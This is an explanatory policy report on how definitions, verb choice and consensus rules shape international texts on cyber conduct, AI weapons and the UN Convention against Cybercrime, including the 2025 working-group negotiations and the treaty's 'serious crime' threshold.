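# Definitions in international texts on cyber, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons: agreement and binding control

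## What a definition does in an international text, and how a text becomes binding

Governments use international treaties, resolutions, declarations and expert-group reports to set out what states should, or must, do about cyber operations, artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons. Each text depends on a few central terms, such as "cybercrime" or "autonomous weapon system", but negotiators often leave those terms undefined, define them provisionally, or pair them with weak verbs. Supporters of this practice consider it necessary to get rival states to agree to the same text. Opponents think it concedes too much, because states can hardly commit to giving up a weapon they have not agreed how to define. Negotiators faced the same problem with landmines, nuclear weapons and terrorism before they faced it with AI.

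Diplomats call any agreed text an instrument, whether or not it is legally binding. A text is legally binding if it creates obligations under international law for the states that accept it.

### From resolution to treaty

Serpa Soares (2016), writing in *UN70* as the UN's chief lawyer, said that the world has no central legislature. States make international law for themselves, by treaty or by custom. Custom arises when states follow a practice in the belief, called *opinio juris*, that the law requires it.

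Many of the texts on cyber and AI come from the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss the principles of disarmament and make recommendations on them. Its formal decisions, called resolutions, bind members on a few internal matters, such as the budget, but not on weapons. The Security Council has more formal power because all UN members have agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out its decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision.

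An Assembly resolution can still start a treaty. It can convene a conference, or set up a group with a mandate, the agreed wording that fixes what the group may produce and by when. Assembly resolutions of 1966 and 1967 convened the conference that drew up the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs treaties. Delegates met in Vienna in the spring of 1968 and the spring of 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969. The convention entered into force on 27 January 1980.

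Under that Convention, each step has its own legal effect. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Elsewhere, it requires the consent of every state that took part in the drafting. A state can then bind itself by signature alone if the treaty provides for this, but many treaties also require ratification. In that case, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue the process, though it also obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not join the treaty.

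Ratification is the act by which a state gives its consent internationally, usually after approval at home. A state that never signed can consent by accession. The treaty enters into force when its conditions are met, commonly a set number of ratifications, and from that day the parties must perform it in good faith. States that stay out are not bound by the treaty, though one of its rules can bind them later if it becomes custom. A party can also make a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies certain provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose. A government that failed to change a definition during negotiations can therefore sometimes limit how it applies to that state when it ratifies.

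### Voting and consensus

In UN practice, a body adopts a text by consensus when it takes no vote and no delegation formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, because delegations can put reservations on record and still let the decision through, according to UN lawyers' opinions collected in a secretariat note by UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law. At the commission's twentieth session, for instance, France let a draft convention on bills of exchange go forward to the General Assembly while stating that its shortcomings would discourage states from joining. Consensus also adds no legal force to a text, so a recommendation adopted this way remains a recommendation.

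The effect of an objection differs from body to body. In most UN organs, any member may demand a vote, and the majority then decides. Where the rules require consensus, one objection is enough to block a decision, and a single participant can "hold the others to ransom", a phrase the UNCITRAL note repeats. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, a special session of the General Assembly set the rules for two disarmament bodies. It required what became the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to decide by consensus, but asked the Disarmament Commission only to make every effort to reach consensus. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, can vote.

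The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows how much the choice of forum matters. As DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts, the rules of the final negotiating conference required consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. A few days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, though its adoption did not bind the three objectors.

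The talks on autonomous weapons take place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states decide by consensus. States adopted this treaty in Geneva on 10 October 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and, among other things, forbids attacks on civilians. The depositary's entry for the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists 50 signatories and 128 parties, and says the treaty entered into force on 2 December 1983.

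The CCW is a framework whose bans and restrictions are set out in protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and any party may propose a new protocol, as UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains. The ICRC's guide for governments, *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, lists the later additions: a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, stricter rules on mines and booby traps in 1996, and a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The CCW's parties decide by consensus as a settled practice. A statement prepared for the Second Review Conference, in the United Nations record, affirmed that they had always proceeded this way and had never taken a decision by vote. The parties to the separate treaty on cluster munitions instead decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, under the rules of procedure that UNODA publishes for their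 meetings.

### What a definition does

A definition establishes which objects or acts a rule covers. Defence ministries use the definition to work out what they would have to give up. If the treaty provides for verification, inspectors also use it to determine what to check.

Wording that serves one of these ends may serve another badly. The CCW's 1995 protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness". A ministry can tell from that phrase that its laser rangefinders are probably not prohibited, but an inspector examining a device would have to infer what its designer intended.

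Drafters have six broad choices for a central term:

- They can omit the definition. Article 39 of the Charter gives the Security Council powers over any "threat to the peace" and leaves the Council to determine when one exists.
- They can describe the term provisionally. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons uses a "working characterization", a description that serves the talks and stays open to change.
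- They can define by function. For the Vienna Convention a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a paper with "declaration" at its head can be one.
- They can define by purpose, as with the blinding lasers. The widest version, the general purpose criterion, covers any item that a state holds for a forbidden purpose.
- They can define by list or numerical threshold. Article 18 of the Charter lists "important questions" that need a two-thirds vote, and some proposals on advanced AI set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training a model.
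- They can leave the definition to national law. Article 43 of the Charter has states ratify agreements on supplying troops "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes", and each constitution supplies the content.

A missing definition does not by itself make a rule weak. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions under Article 39 because it has the authority to decide what the article's undefined terms cover. The duty to register treaties with the UN works similarly. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the General Assembly has never precisely defined "treaty" or "international agreement" for registration, yet members must register both, and the UN Secretariat has developed a practice on what counts. Where a treaty creates no body to interpret an undefined term, each government interprets it for itself.

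Definitions based on numbers or lists are easier to check than those based on purpose or function, because inspectors can count and officials can compare an item with a list. But they also become outdated sooner. A manufacturer can design a product that falls just below the number, and a list drawn up this year omits whatever engineers build next year.

### Softening the verb, or leaving out a field

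Negotiators can also weaken a text without changing its definitions, for example by choosing a weaker verb. In a treaty, "shall" normally marks an obligation, "should" gives advice, and a clause in which states "encourage" something is weaker still. The Charter contains both binding and advisory language. Under Article 25, members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Under Article 36, when the Council recommends how states might settle a dispute, it "should" take into account that legal disputes generally belong before the International Court of Justice. Defining "legal dispute" more precisely would not make this advice a duty.

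A different method is to exclude a field. The definition stays exact and the verb stays strong, but the rule does not cover some situations. Article 1 of the original CCW limited the treaty to situations in which the Geneva Conventions apply between states and to certain wars of national liberation, which left out ordinary civil wars. Even if a laser met the definition in the 1995 protocol exactly, the prohibition would not formally have applied to its use in such a war. The parties adopted an amendment in 2001 to close this gap for the protocols it affected. An exclusion for national defence has the same effect in an AI agreement, because companies and civilian agencies may have firm duties while the armed forces have none.

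The three devices need separate treatment because a dispute that appears to be about a definition may instead be about a verb or an exclusion. For example, a state may accept a precise description of a weapon but refuse any sentence that begins "states shall not".

### Soft law, ambiguity and interpretation

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the best-known account of why states accept weaker texts. They define hard law as combining precise rules, binding obligation and delegation, which means that a third party such as a court interprets and applies the rules. Soft law relaxes one or more of these. A ratified treaty is therefore soft in precision if it leaves a term undefined, and a non-binding resolution is soft in obligation even if its definitions are exact. Abbott and Snidal argue that soft agreements are easier to reach, require states to give up less sovereignty, allow compromise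 between different interests, and leave room to adjust when states do not know how a problem will develop. The last advantage matters a good deal when the technology under negotiation changes during the talks.

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open so that parties who disagree can each accept it. The autonomous weapons mandate of November 2026 is an example. Russia refused the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". In remarks quoted in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026), the UN's disarmament chief took this wording to leave a binding treaty possible.

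The Vienna Convention sets out how to interpret ambiguous wording in a treaty. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, and later practice that establishes their agreement on the meaning. A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one. If the result is still ambiguous or obscure, or is manifestly absurd, Article 32 allows the interpreter to use the preparatory work (the drafts and records of the negotiation). If a treaty has several authentic languages, the interpreter presumes under Article 33 that the terms mean the same in each.

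These rules limit the effect of ambiguity. A court deciding a case will settle on one reading, and the government that relied on the other will lose. But the court can decide only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and many disputes never reach a court. Meanwhile, each government applies its own reading. The preparatory work may not help settle the meaning either, if it records only that the delegations disagreed.

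Definitions reduce this problem but do not remove it, because their own words, such as "specifically designed", also need interpreting. *Article 31*, a commentary on the Convention's general rule of interpretation, starts from the premise that no legal text is perfect enough to rule out doubt about its scope.

### The argument for softening

The argument for soft drafting is that vague terms make it easier for states to join, joining builds habits, and those habits become law over time. The argument depends on all three steps, and there is a serious objection to each.

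Vague terms plausibly bring in more states. The UNCITRAL note records the complaint that consensus produces the "lowest common denominator", but it also says that consensus may raise the chances of adopting anything at all. However, joining may be easy simply because the state gives up nothing. Vagueness can also keep states out. A ministry that cannot tell whether a rule covers systems it already owns has a reason to wait, particularly if its lawyers expect a court or an ally to read the rule broadly.

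Once a state joins an agreement, its officials attend meetings, file reports and learn a common vocabulary, and supporters expect the state's conduct to change as a result. But a government that interprets the central term in its own way can carry on as before and call this compliance. Showing that a habit of compliance has formed would require evidence that the state did something it would not otherwise have done, which attendance and reporting alone do not provide.

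There are precedents for a non-binding text becoming binding. The UN Treaty Collection guide cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which its makers did not originally intend to be binding, but whose provisions may have reflected custom or gained binding force as custom later. The guide also describes the ozone treaties, where a framework convention of 1985 set general objectives and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific obligations. The ozone treaties are a weaker precedent because the 1985 text was already a treaty, and the protocol came from negotiation between states rather than from their practice.

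Custom requires *opinio juris*, a state's belief that it is legally bound, and a state that accepted only "should" can answer that it never held that belief. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, also argue that hard and soft law can be antagonists as well as alternatives or complements, as when a state promotes a soft text to weaken a binding one. On their account, the soft text may be the reason no treaty follows.

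None of this refutes soft drafting in general. It does mean that a long list of signatories cannot stand in for the later links.

### Two tests, and a problem of selection

In every case, we therefore need to know who agreed, whether they included the states that hold the technology, and what those states became bound to do.

It matters which states agree to a treaty because it creates no obligations for states that have not joined it. A vote count is a poor guide to this. In the 154 votes for the Arms Trade Treaty, a small importer of rifles counted as much as a large exporter, and a state that votes to adopt a text has not yet ratified it. A ban joined only by states without the weapon may still shape opinion or discourage other states from acquiring it, but it does not limit existing arsenals.

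To judge what states became bound to do, this report looks for binding control, meaning a legally binding rule that forbids or limits something a state could otherwise lawfully do. A clause affirming that IHL applies to autonomous weapons scores low on this test, even if it is in a treaty and uses "shall", because states at war must already follow IHL. A modest ban on one type of device scores higher because it adds a new limit.

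Comparing the answers across cases can make wording seem more important than it is, because the same conditions can affect both the definition and the outcome. When a technology has great military value, or when rivals distrust each other, negotiators use vague wording because nothing else will pass, and those same conditions make a binding rule unlikely whatever the wording. Vague definitions and weak outcomes would then occur together even if the wording made no difference. Similarly, a treaty with an exact definition may have succeeded because few armies wanted the weapon, which would also have made the definition easy to write.

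There are too few cases for any statistical correction to separate these causes, so the order of events is more helpful. If a state refused a rule and then accepted it after negotiators narrowed the definition, the definition probably mattered. If the state still refuses to be bound once the definition is settled, something else was probably the obstacle.

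## United Nations resolutions on state conduct in cyberspace

Russia put state conduct in cyberspace on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote that December as resolution 53/70. Since then, UN members have agreed on eleven voluntary norms, a statement that international law applies to cyberspace, and a permanent forum to discuss both. They have not agreed on a definition of the subject or any new binding rule.

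Resolution 53/70, published as the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), is two pages long and consists mostly of a request for opinions. The Assembly invited governments to send the Secretary-General their views on information security in general, on the "definition of basic notions" in the field, and on whether to develop international principles that would make global networks more secure. It gave unauthorized interference with information systems and misuse of them as examples of notions that might need defining. Governments were free not to reply. Russia's later drafts kept the same title, so the resolution numbers are the easiest way to tell them apart.

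### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

The terms "cybersecurity" and "information security" overlap, but a treaty on one could differ a good deal from a treaty on the other. "Cybersecurity" usually refers to protecting networks, devices and the data on them. "Information security" can also cover the content that travels over networks, so a government that takes this wider view may treat a hostile news campaign as the same kind of threat as a computer virus.

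In *Cyber Norm Emergence at the United Nations*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Maurer (2011) writes that the United States and European states suspected that governments would use a treaty on information security to limit freedom of information. He cites Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, who concluded that Russian thinking on information warfare put considerable emphasis on controlling mass media content.

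A draft code of conduct that Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan later circulated at the UN, in September 2011, suggests that this suspicion had some basis. Subscribing states would try to prevent others from using their technologies and other advantages to threaten a country's "political, economic and social security". That phrase could cover a foreign website that helps people organise protests, even though the website damages no computer.

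The United States also had a military reason to be wary. Maurer cites three experts at the Russian defence ministry who argued that the leader in the field had an incentive not to limit the use of such technology. Because both reasons gave American officials grounds for wariness, it is hard to tell how much they objected to a particular definition and how much to any treaty at all.

UN texts now mostly refer to "information and communications technologies" (ICTs), which avoids choosing between competing terms. The latest UN working group dealt with "security of and in the use of" ICTs. Governments can read that title differently, as being about protecting networks or about what people do with them.

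### When the request for definitions disappeared

The United States voted against Russia's draft from 2005 to 2008 and co-sponsored it for the first time in 2010. Maurer compared the 2010 draft with the 1998 original and listed two key changes. The request for definitions had gone, which he thought significant because agreed definitions would arguably have been a first step towards a cyber arms control treaty. "International concepts" and "possible measures" had also replaced "international principles". Maurer does not claim that Russia dropped the request in 2010 or that doing so won US support, though it would be natural to infer both.

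The texts in between show a different order of events. In resolution 59/61 of 2004, the UN General Assembly still asked for definitions of basic notions. A year later, in resolution 60/45, it dropped that request and asked four questions, including ones about national efforts to strengthen information security and measures the international community could take. A United Nations report lists the same four questions for the 2009 resolution, and the Assembly repeated them in 2010. By 2004, the phrase "relevant international concepts" had already replaced "international principles".

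The American position changed in almost the opposite way to what the simple story would predict:

| Resolutions | Did the Assembly ask for definitions? | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2004 | Yes | Let the text pass without a vote |
| 2005 to 2008 | No | Voted against |
| 2009 | No | Let the text pass without a vote |
| 2010 | No | Co-sponsored |

The United States did not oppose seven resolutions that asked for definitions, but it opposed the first four that omitted this request. Removing the request may have been necessary for American co-sponsorship in 2010, but it was clearly not sufficient, because the co-sponsorship came five years after the removal.

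The UN General Assembly's 2010 draft welcomed a report that a Group of Governmental Experts had finished that summer, invited states to take its recommendations into account, and provided for another group in 2012. The 2004 resolution's phrase "possible measures to limit the threats" had become "possible strategies to address the threats" by 2010, which sounds less like arms control. The number of sponsors grew from 13 for the 2007 draft to 28, including the United States and Germany, when Russia introduced the 2010 draft. Eight more states, including Australia, Canada, India and Japan, joined before the First Committee adopted it without a vote on 28 October, according to the committee's report to the UN General Assembly (2010).

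The experts' report, which an American official had helped to write, recommended "finding possibilities to elaborate common terms and definitions". So although the resolution that the United States co-sponsored that year no longer asked for definitions itself, it indirectly pointed states towards work on them.

Politics explains the American votes better than the text does. American opposition began in October 2005, when relations between Washington and the UN were at a historic low, and ended after Barack Obama took office and sought a "reset" with Russia. In November 2009 a Russian delegation discussed cyber issues with American officials in Washington, and in January 2010 the Obama administration presented a paper meant to bring the two sides closer. Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and during the war in Georgia in 2008 had also drawn attention to the subject. Writing in 2011, Maurer thought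 it too early to tell whether the United States had changed its strategy or only its tactics. His caution was reasonable, since the United States was not among the original sponsors of the UN General Assembly's 2013 draft.

### From expert groups to the Global Mechanism

Most of the substance came from the expert groups. Each had 15 to 25 government-nominated members, met behind closed doors, and could report only if all members agreed. The first group met in 2004 and 2005 and failed to produce a report. A.A. Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation, said the main obstacle was the question of whether existing international law, including IHL, sufficiently regulates the hostile use of ICTs for political and military purposes. Defining "information security" would not have settled this question, which has divided every later group as well.

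After the 2010 report, a third group affirmed in 2013 that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies to states' use of ICTs. A fourth agreed in 2015 on eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour, and the Assembly then endorsed them by consensus. According to Meyer (2026), a former Canadian ambassador who advises the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, the norms include commitments not to target critical civilian infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or use proxies.

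A fifth group ended in 2017 without a report because its members could not agree on how international law applies, in particular the rules on self-defence and IHL. In 2018 the Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. One, sponsored by the United States, continued the expert groups. The other, sponsored by Russia, created an open-ended working group (OEWG), which any UN member can join. Both bodies adopted reports by consensus in 2021, although many diplomats had expected them to diverge. A second OEWG continued the work until 2025.

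On 11 July 2025 the second OEWG adopted its final report and agreed on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*, a guide by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, describes a yearly plenary session, a thematic group on specific security challenges, another on helping states build their capacity, and a review conference every five years. The 2026 schedule put the organisational session in March, the first plenary in July and the thematic groups in the week of 7 to 11 December.

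States ended the contest between rival bodies by agreeing to a single track, the Mechanism. It cannot make law. The UN OEWG's draft *Elements for the Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism on ICT Security* lists "additional legally binding obligations as appropriate" among the topics for discussion, but the Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus, so one state can block any decision.

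### One norm: critical infrastructure

Under the sixth of the 2015 norms, a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. The experts did not define "critical infrastructure", "damages" or "impairs", which leaves much of the norm's interpretation to each government.

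Officials in one state might plant hidden software in the control system of another state's power grid and leave it dormant. They can argue that they have neither damaged nor impaired anything, since the grid still supplies power. The other government can reply that it no longer controls its own grid and will have to pay to replace parts of it. The wording supports both readings. If software aimed at a ministry spreads to a hospital, the state that released it can say that the harm was not intentional. If a private group carries out the operation, the dispute is about what the state knew and whether it gave support.

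A further difficulty is that the norm covers only activity that violates international law. Digital Watch reports that states agree they still have work to do on how to assess whether someone has committed an internationally wrongful act in cyberspace. A government that reads existing law narrowly will therefore read the norm narrowly too. If the activity is already unlawful, the norm adds no new limit on what a state may do.

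Ghana and Fiji insisted during the 2025 talks that each state must decide for itself what counts as critical infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. This helps smaller states. Malawi, which told the talks of a breach in its passport system in 2024, can treat that system as critical even if a list drawn up by richer states would have left it out. But an attacker may not know, or may claim not to know, what the target state has designated as critical. International humanitarian law governs the further question of whether a power station that supplies both a city and an air base is a lawful military target in wartime.

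Dormant software is a realistic case. Meyer writes that placing malware in power grids, transport controls and water systems is evidently widespread, and that states have often broken the norms. In 2025 the United States asked the working group to address malware that potential adversaries place in infrastructure in advance. The group could not agree, and the final report does not mention such malware.

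A definition of critical infrastructure would settle some of these arguments, but not the question of when dormant software counts as damage. The norm would also still use "should", so a state could accept a full list of sectors and remain legally free to ignore the norm where no other law forbade the act.

### What states cut in 2025

The chair of the second OEWG, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, issued a first draft and several revisions before the final report. Digital Watch followed the changes during the last session, and CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*, by a civil society project on digital governance, compares the first two versions. The main losses were these:

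| Proposed text | Result | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| A test for when an ICT operation may be a use of force | Removed | Russia, Cuba, Iran and others |
| A statement that IHL applies | Left out | Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Belarus, Nicaragua and others |
| Promotion of ICTs for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | "Exclusively" removed | United States, Italy, El Salvador, Brazil |
| A list of critical infrastructure sectors | Removed | Russia |
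| Adoption of a voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms | Put off for more discussion | Russia, Iran |
| A recommendation to collect proposals for new norms | Removed, though the report allows that new norms could emerge | United States, Netherlands, Canada and others |
| A separate thematic group on international law | Dropped | United States, European Union, China and others |

The test for a use of force was the closest thing in the drafts to a definition of a cyberattack. Under it, an ICT operation may be a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that counts as one. If an ICT operation opened a dam and flooded a valley, states would compare it with bombing the dam. The EU, Britain, South Korea and Australia were among the test's supporters. The test would not have created a new prohibition, because the Charter already forbids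 the use of force, but it would have made it harder for a state to claim that the prohibition did not cover its conduct. The chair removed the test in the first revision, before the final session began.

Supporters of including IHL, among them the African Group, wanted to confirm that it protects civilians from cyber operations in wartime. Opponents have argued that discussing the laws of war would imply acceptance of armed conflict in cyberspace and so encourage states to militarise it. States could not agree to repeat the 2021 expert report's recognition that IHL applies in situations of armed conflict, but that recognition arguably still stands because the 2025 drafts reaffirmed the earlier reports.

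The separate group on international law would have been the natural place to work out what the undefined terms mean in law, but it met resistance. The EU and Australia preferred to deal with law across all the groups, and China thought a separate group would upset the balance between law and norms. The United States objected because some states had announced that they would use the group to pursue new binding obligations.

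In these cuts, Russia and its partners removed text that would have made existing law more specific, while Western states removed text that could have led to new rules. To block the text it feared, each side gave up some that it wanted. According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), Canada "profoundly regretted" at the closing meeting that the report did not capture the agreement it saw emerging on international law. The Arab Group also regretted the loss of a dedicated place for the subject, but joined the consensus.

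States have not agreed on common definitions either. Digital Watch notes that some delegations have regularly proposed a shared terminology, while others have resisted it as a distraction from more practical measures. So far states have agreed only to exchange their national terms, and the 2025 drafts encouraged them to keep doing so voluntarily. This exchange can show officials where their terms differ, but it does not require any state to adopt another's definitions.

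### Russia's convention and the Western reply

Russia has wanted a treaty from the start. Its defence minister from 2001 to 2007, Sergey Ivanov, spoke of developing international legal regimes to prevent uses of information technology that threaten stability. A week after the code of conduct of September 2011, Russia published a concept for a Convention on International Information Security. Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria later joined Russia in an updated version. When the OEWG closed in July 2025, Russia again called for a universal convention and rejected the "automatic and unconditional application of international law to the digital sphere".

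Supporters of a treaty argue that cyberspace is unlike other areas of state conduct, that existing law has gaps, and that only new rules can fill them. Most states disagree, according to Digital Watch. An American diplomat quoted by Maurer said that the laws governing the use of kinetic weapons should also govern state behaviour in cyberspace. Opponents add that a new treaty could cause confusion about rules that already bind everyone. Maurer also cites the political scientist Joseph Nye, who reported further American objections: that no one could verify or enforce a ban on offensive tools, that such a ban might hinder defence, and that an agreement could make censorship look legitimate.

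Nye's argument about verification is strong. Code is harder to inspect than missiles because it is easy to copy and hide, and teams that test their own country's networks use many of the same tools as attackers. But a treaty could prohibit an effect, such as disabling a hospital, rather than a tool. States would still have to establish who caused the effect, but they would not need to search one another's computers. Nye's objection is therefore stronger against an arms control treaty than against a narrow rule on targets.

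The Western argument that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary holds only if states know how that law applies, and in 2025 they could not agree on a sentence about the use of force. Russia asks for binding rules because the law is unclear, yet it opposed text that would have made the law clearer. Russia and Iran also resisted linking commercial hacking tools to the existing norms, because the link might make those norms seem legally binding. Russia probably wants a treaty based on its own idea of information security, rather than having the 2015 norms become law.

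### A durable framework or decades without a rule

Meyer views the UN process fairly favourably. He points out that the 2025 report reaffirms the 2015 norms, has universal support, and creates the first permanent UN forum on the subject. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the result showed that collective action was still possible "even in the most challenging international security environment", according to the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The expert and working groups have adopted six final reports by consensus since 2010, and both Russia and the United States took part each time.

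The process has also changed some behaviour. In May 2024 the UN launched a directory of contact points, which officials can use to reach their counterparts in other governments during a cyber incident. Most states have named a contact, and the UN has tested whether the entries work. The change is modest, but many governments previously had no agreed person to call. The directory did not require a definition of a cyberattack, because an official can ask for an explanation of a power failure before anyone decides whether to call it one.

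Critics are right that the states with the most capable cyber forces have accepted nothing that limits those forces. In the 27 years between resolution 53/70 and the Global Mechanism, the process produced no binding control. Its statements on the Charter confirm law that already applied, and its norms are voluntary. States also first affirmed in 2021 that the norms do not replace or alter their binding obligations, and the chair put that passage back into the 2025 draft. This affirmation makes it harder to argue that the norms are becoming customary law.

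Meyer would like the Mechanism to review how each state carries out its commitments, as the UN periodically reviews human rights. Each government would have to explain in public how it interprets the norms, including whether it thinks dormant malware in a power grid counts as damage, although the norms would remain non-binding. Under the consensus rule, a state that expects awkward questions can block the review. States that want a binding text could instead ask the General Assembly to start a negotiation by majority vote, as Russia and its supporters did for the cybercrime treaty.

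## The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime

Governments have kept the norms for their own conduct in cyberspace voluntary, but they have agreed a binding treaty on cybercrime. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, also called the Hanoi Convention after the city where states first signed it, is not yet in force. It will require its parties to criminalize certain acts, give their police powers over electronic data, and help one another collect evidence.

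### From the 2019 vote to three ratifications

Russia proposed the treaty in 2017. On 27 December 2019 the General Assembly adopted resolution 74/247, which set up a committee to draft it. Schjolberg's *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime* reports the vote as 79 to 60. The United States, the European Union and their allies opposed the resolution. They were satisfied with the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which states outside Europe can also join. They also suspected that Russia wanted to oblige other countries to help with its censorship and surveillance.

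The drafting committee approved a text on 8 August 2024. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and the signing ceremony took place in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, as VietnamPlus' *Chống tội phạm mạng xuyên biên giới đòi hỏi sự thấu hiểu* (2026) records. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reported 72 state signatories in Hanoi, but one of them was the European Union, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Russia, China, Iran, Britain and France signed there.

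According to the change log in Overheid.nl's register, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, fourteen more states signed in September 2026, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway. That brought the total to 95, the same figure that Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) gave in early November. The United States has not signed. After the ceremony, a State Department spokesperson told The Record that Washington "continues to review the treaty".

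Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified the convention, all between February and April 2026. It enters into force on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification or accession, so 37 more are needed. After the signing in Hanoi, the GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, expected that reaching forty "should not take long", which looks optimistic a year later.

### Two vocabularies in one title

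Resolution 74/247 called for a convention on "countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", but Western states preferred the narrower term "cybercrime". The drafters kept both terms for a long time. One UN negotiating text printed them side by side in square brackets, which usually mark wording that delegations have not agreed on.

The final title includes both. It begins with "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime" and continues, after a semicolon, with cooperation against "certain crimes committed by means of information and communications technology systems" and the sharing of electronic evidence of "serious crimes". The chair proposed the semicolon on the last day of decisions and called it a minor editorial change, but it may have been useful, since a colon would have invited readers to read the second half as explaining what "cybercrime"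 means.

No such explanation appears anywhere else. In the full text, the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), Article 2 has fifteen definitions and "cybercrime" is not one of them. The drafters had put off the article on terms until they had settled the main provisions, and by then they hardly needed the word. Articles 7 to 17 list the acts that each party must make criminal:

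- gaining illegal access to a system, intercepting private transmissions, and interfering with data or systems;
- dealing in tools or passwords meant for those offences;
- forgery, theft and fraud by computer;
- distributing child sexual abuse material, grooming children, and sharing intimate images without consent;
- laundering the proceeds.

A prosecutor has to prove one of the listed offences, but never that it was "cybercrime". The *Explanatory notes* from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) distinguish offences "established in accordance with" the Convention, meaning those on the list, from offences "covered by" it, which could include other serious crimes. In a revised draft, the drafters replaced the broader phrase with the narrower one almost everywhere outside the preamble and the chapter on technical assistance.

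Russia's side had more success with the name of the equipment. The Budapest Convention uses "computer system", while the UN text uses "information and communications technology system". The UN definition covers any device, or group of connected devices, that gathers, stores and automatically processes electronic data under a program. Phones and servers both qualify, much as they would under the older term. Because the definition describes only the machines and not the content on them, the new name did not by itself bring in the wider Russian idea of information security.

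### "Serious crime" and national penalties

The definition with the most consequences is that of "serious crime": conduct punishable by a maximum of at least four years in prison, or by a heavier penalty. The negotiating text had offered three options for the evidence that states would share. It could concern only the offences in the Convention, or serious crimes, or any criminal offence. The final text varies the scope according to the power:

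| Power | Offences to which it applies |
|---|---|
| Collecting electronic evidence at home | Any criminal offence |
| Sharing electronic evidence with another party | Offences in the Convention, and any serious crime |
| Extradition | Offences in the Convention only |

Each country decides which acts reach the four-year threshold. A parliament that raises the maximum sentence for an offence from three years to four brings that offence within the treaty's rules on evidence without any other party's agreement. The offence need not involve a computer, as long as some of the evidence is electronic. This helps detectives obtain a murder suspect's messages from a foreign company, but it also helps governments that punish criticism with long sentences obtain evidence against their critics.

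Article 2 does not specify whose law must set the penalty. Article 42, however, covers requests about offences outside the Convention, where the conduct may be lawful in the state receiving the request. That provision makes sense only if a penalty under the requesting state's law is sufficient on its own.

### An insult punishable in one state and lawful in another

Suppose that state A punishes insults to its head of state with up to four years in prison, while in state B the same words are lawful. A blogger from A, now living in B, posts such an insult from an account with a company in B. Both states are parties to the Convention, and they have no other treaty on legal assistance. (If they had one, its rules on refusal would normally apply instead.)

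B does not have to make the insult a crime, because it is not on the Convention's list. B also does not have to extradite the blogger, because the duty to extradite covers only listed offences that are crimes in both states. The Convention's rules on sharing evidence do cover the insult, because it counts as a serious crime.

A would probably begin by asking B to have the company preserve the account data. Under Article 42, B must have the data preserved for at least 60 days. B cannot refuse simply because the insult is lawful there, unless it has reserved the right to refuse in such cases. A can also ask B to keep the request confidential, including from the blogger.

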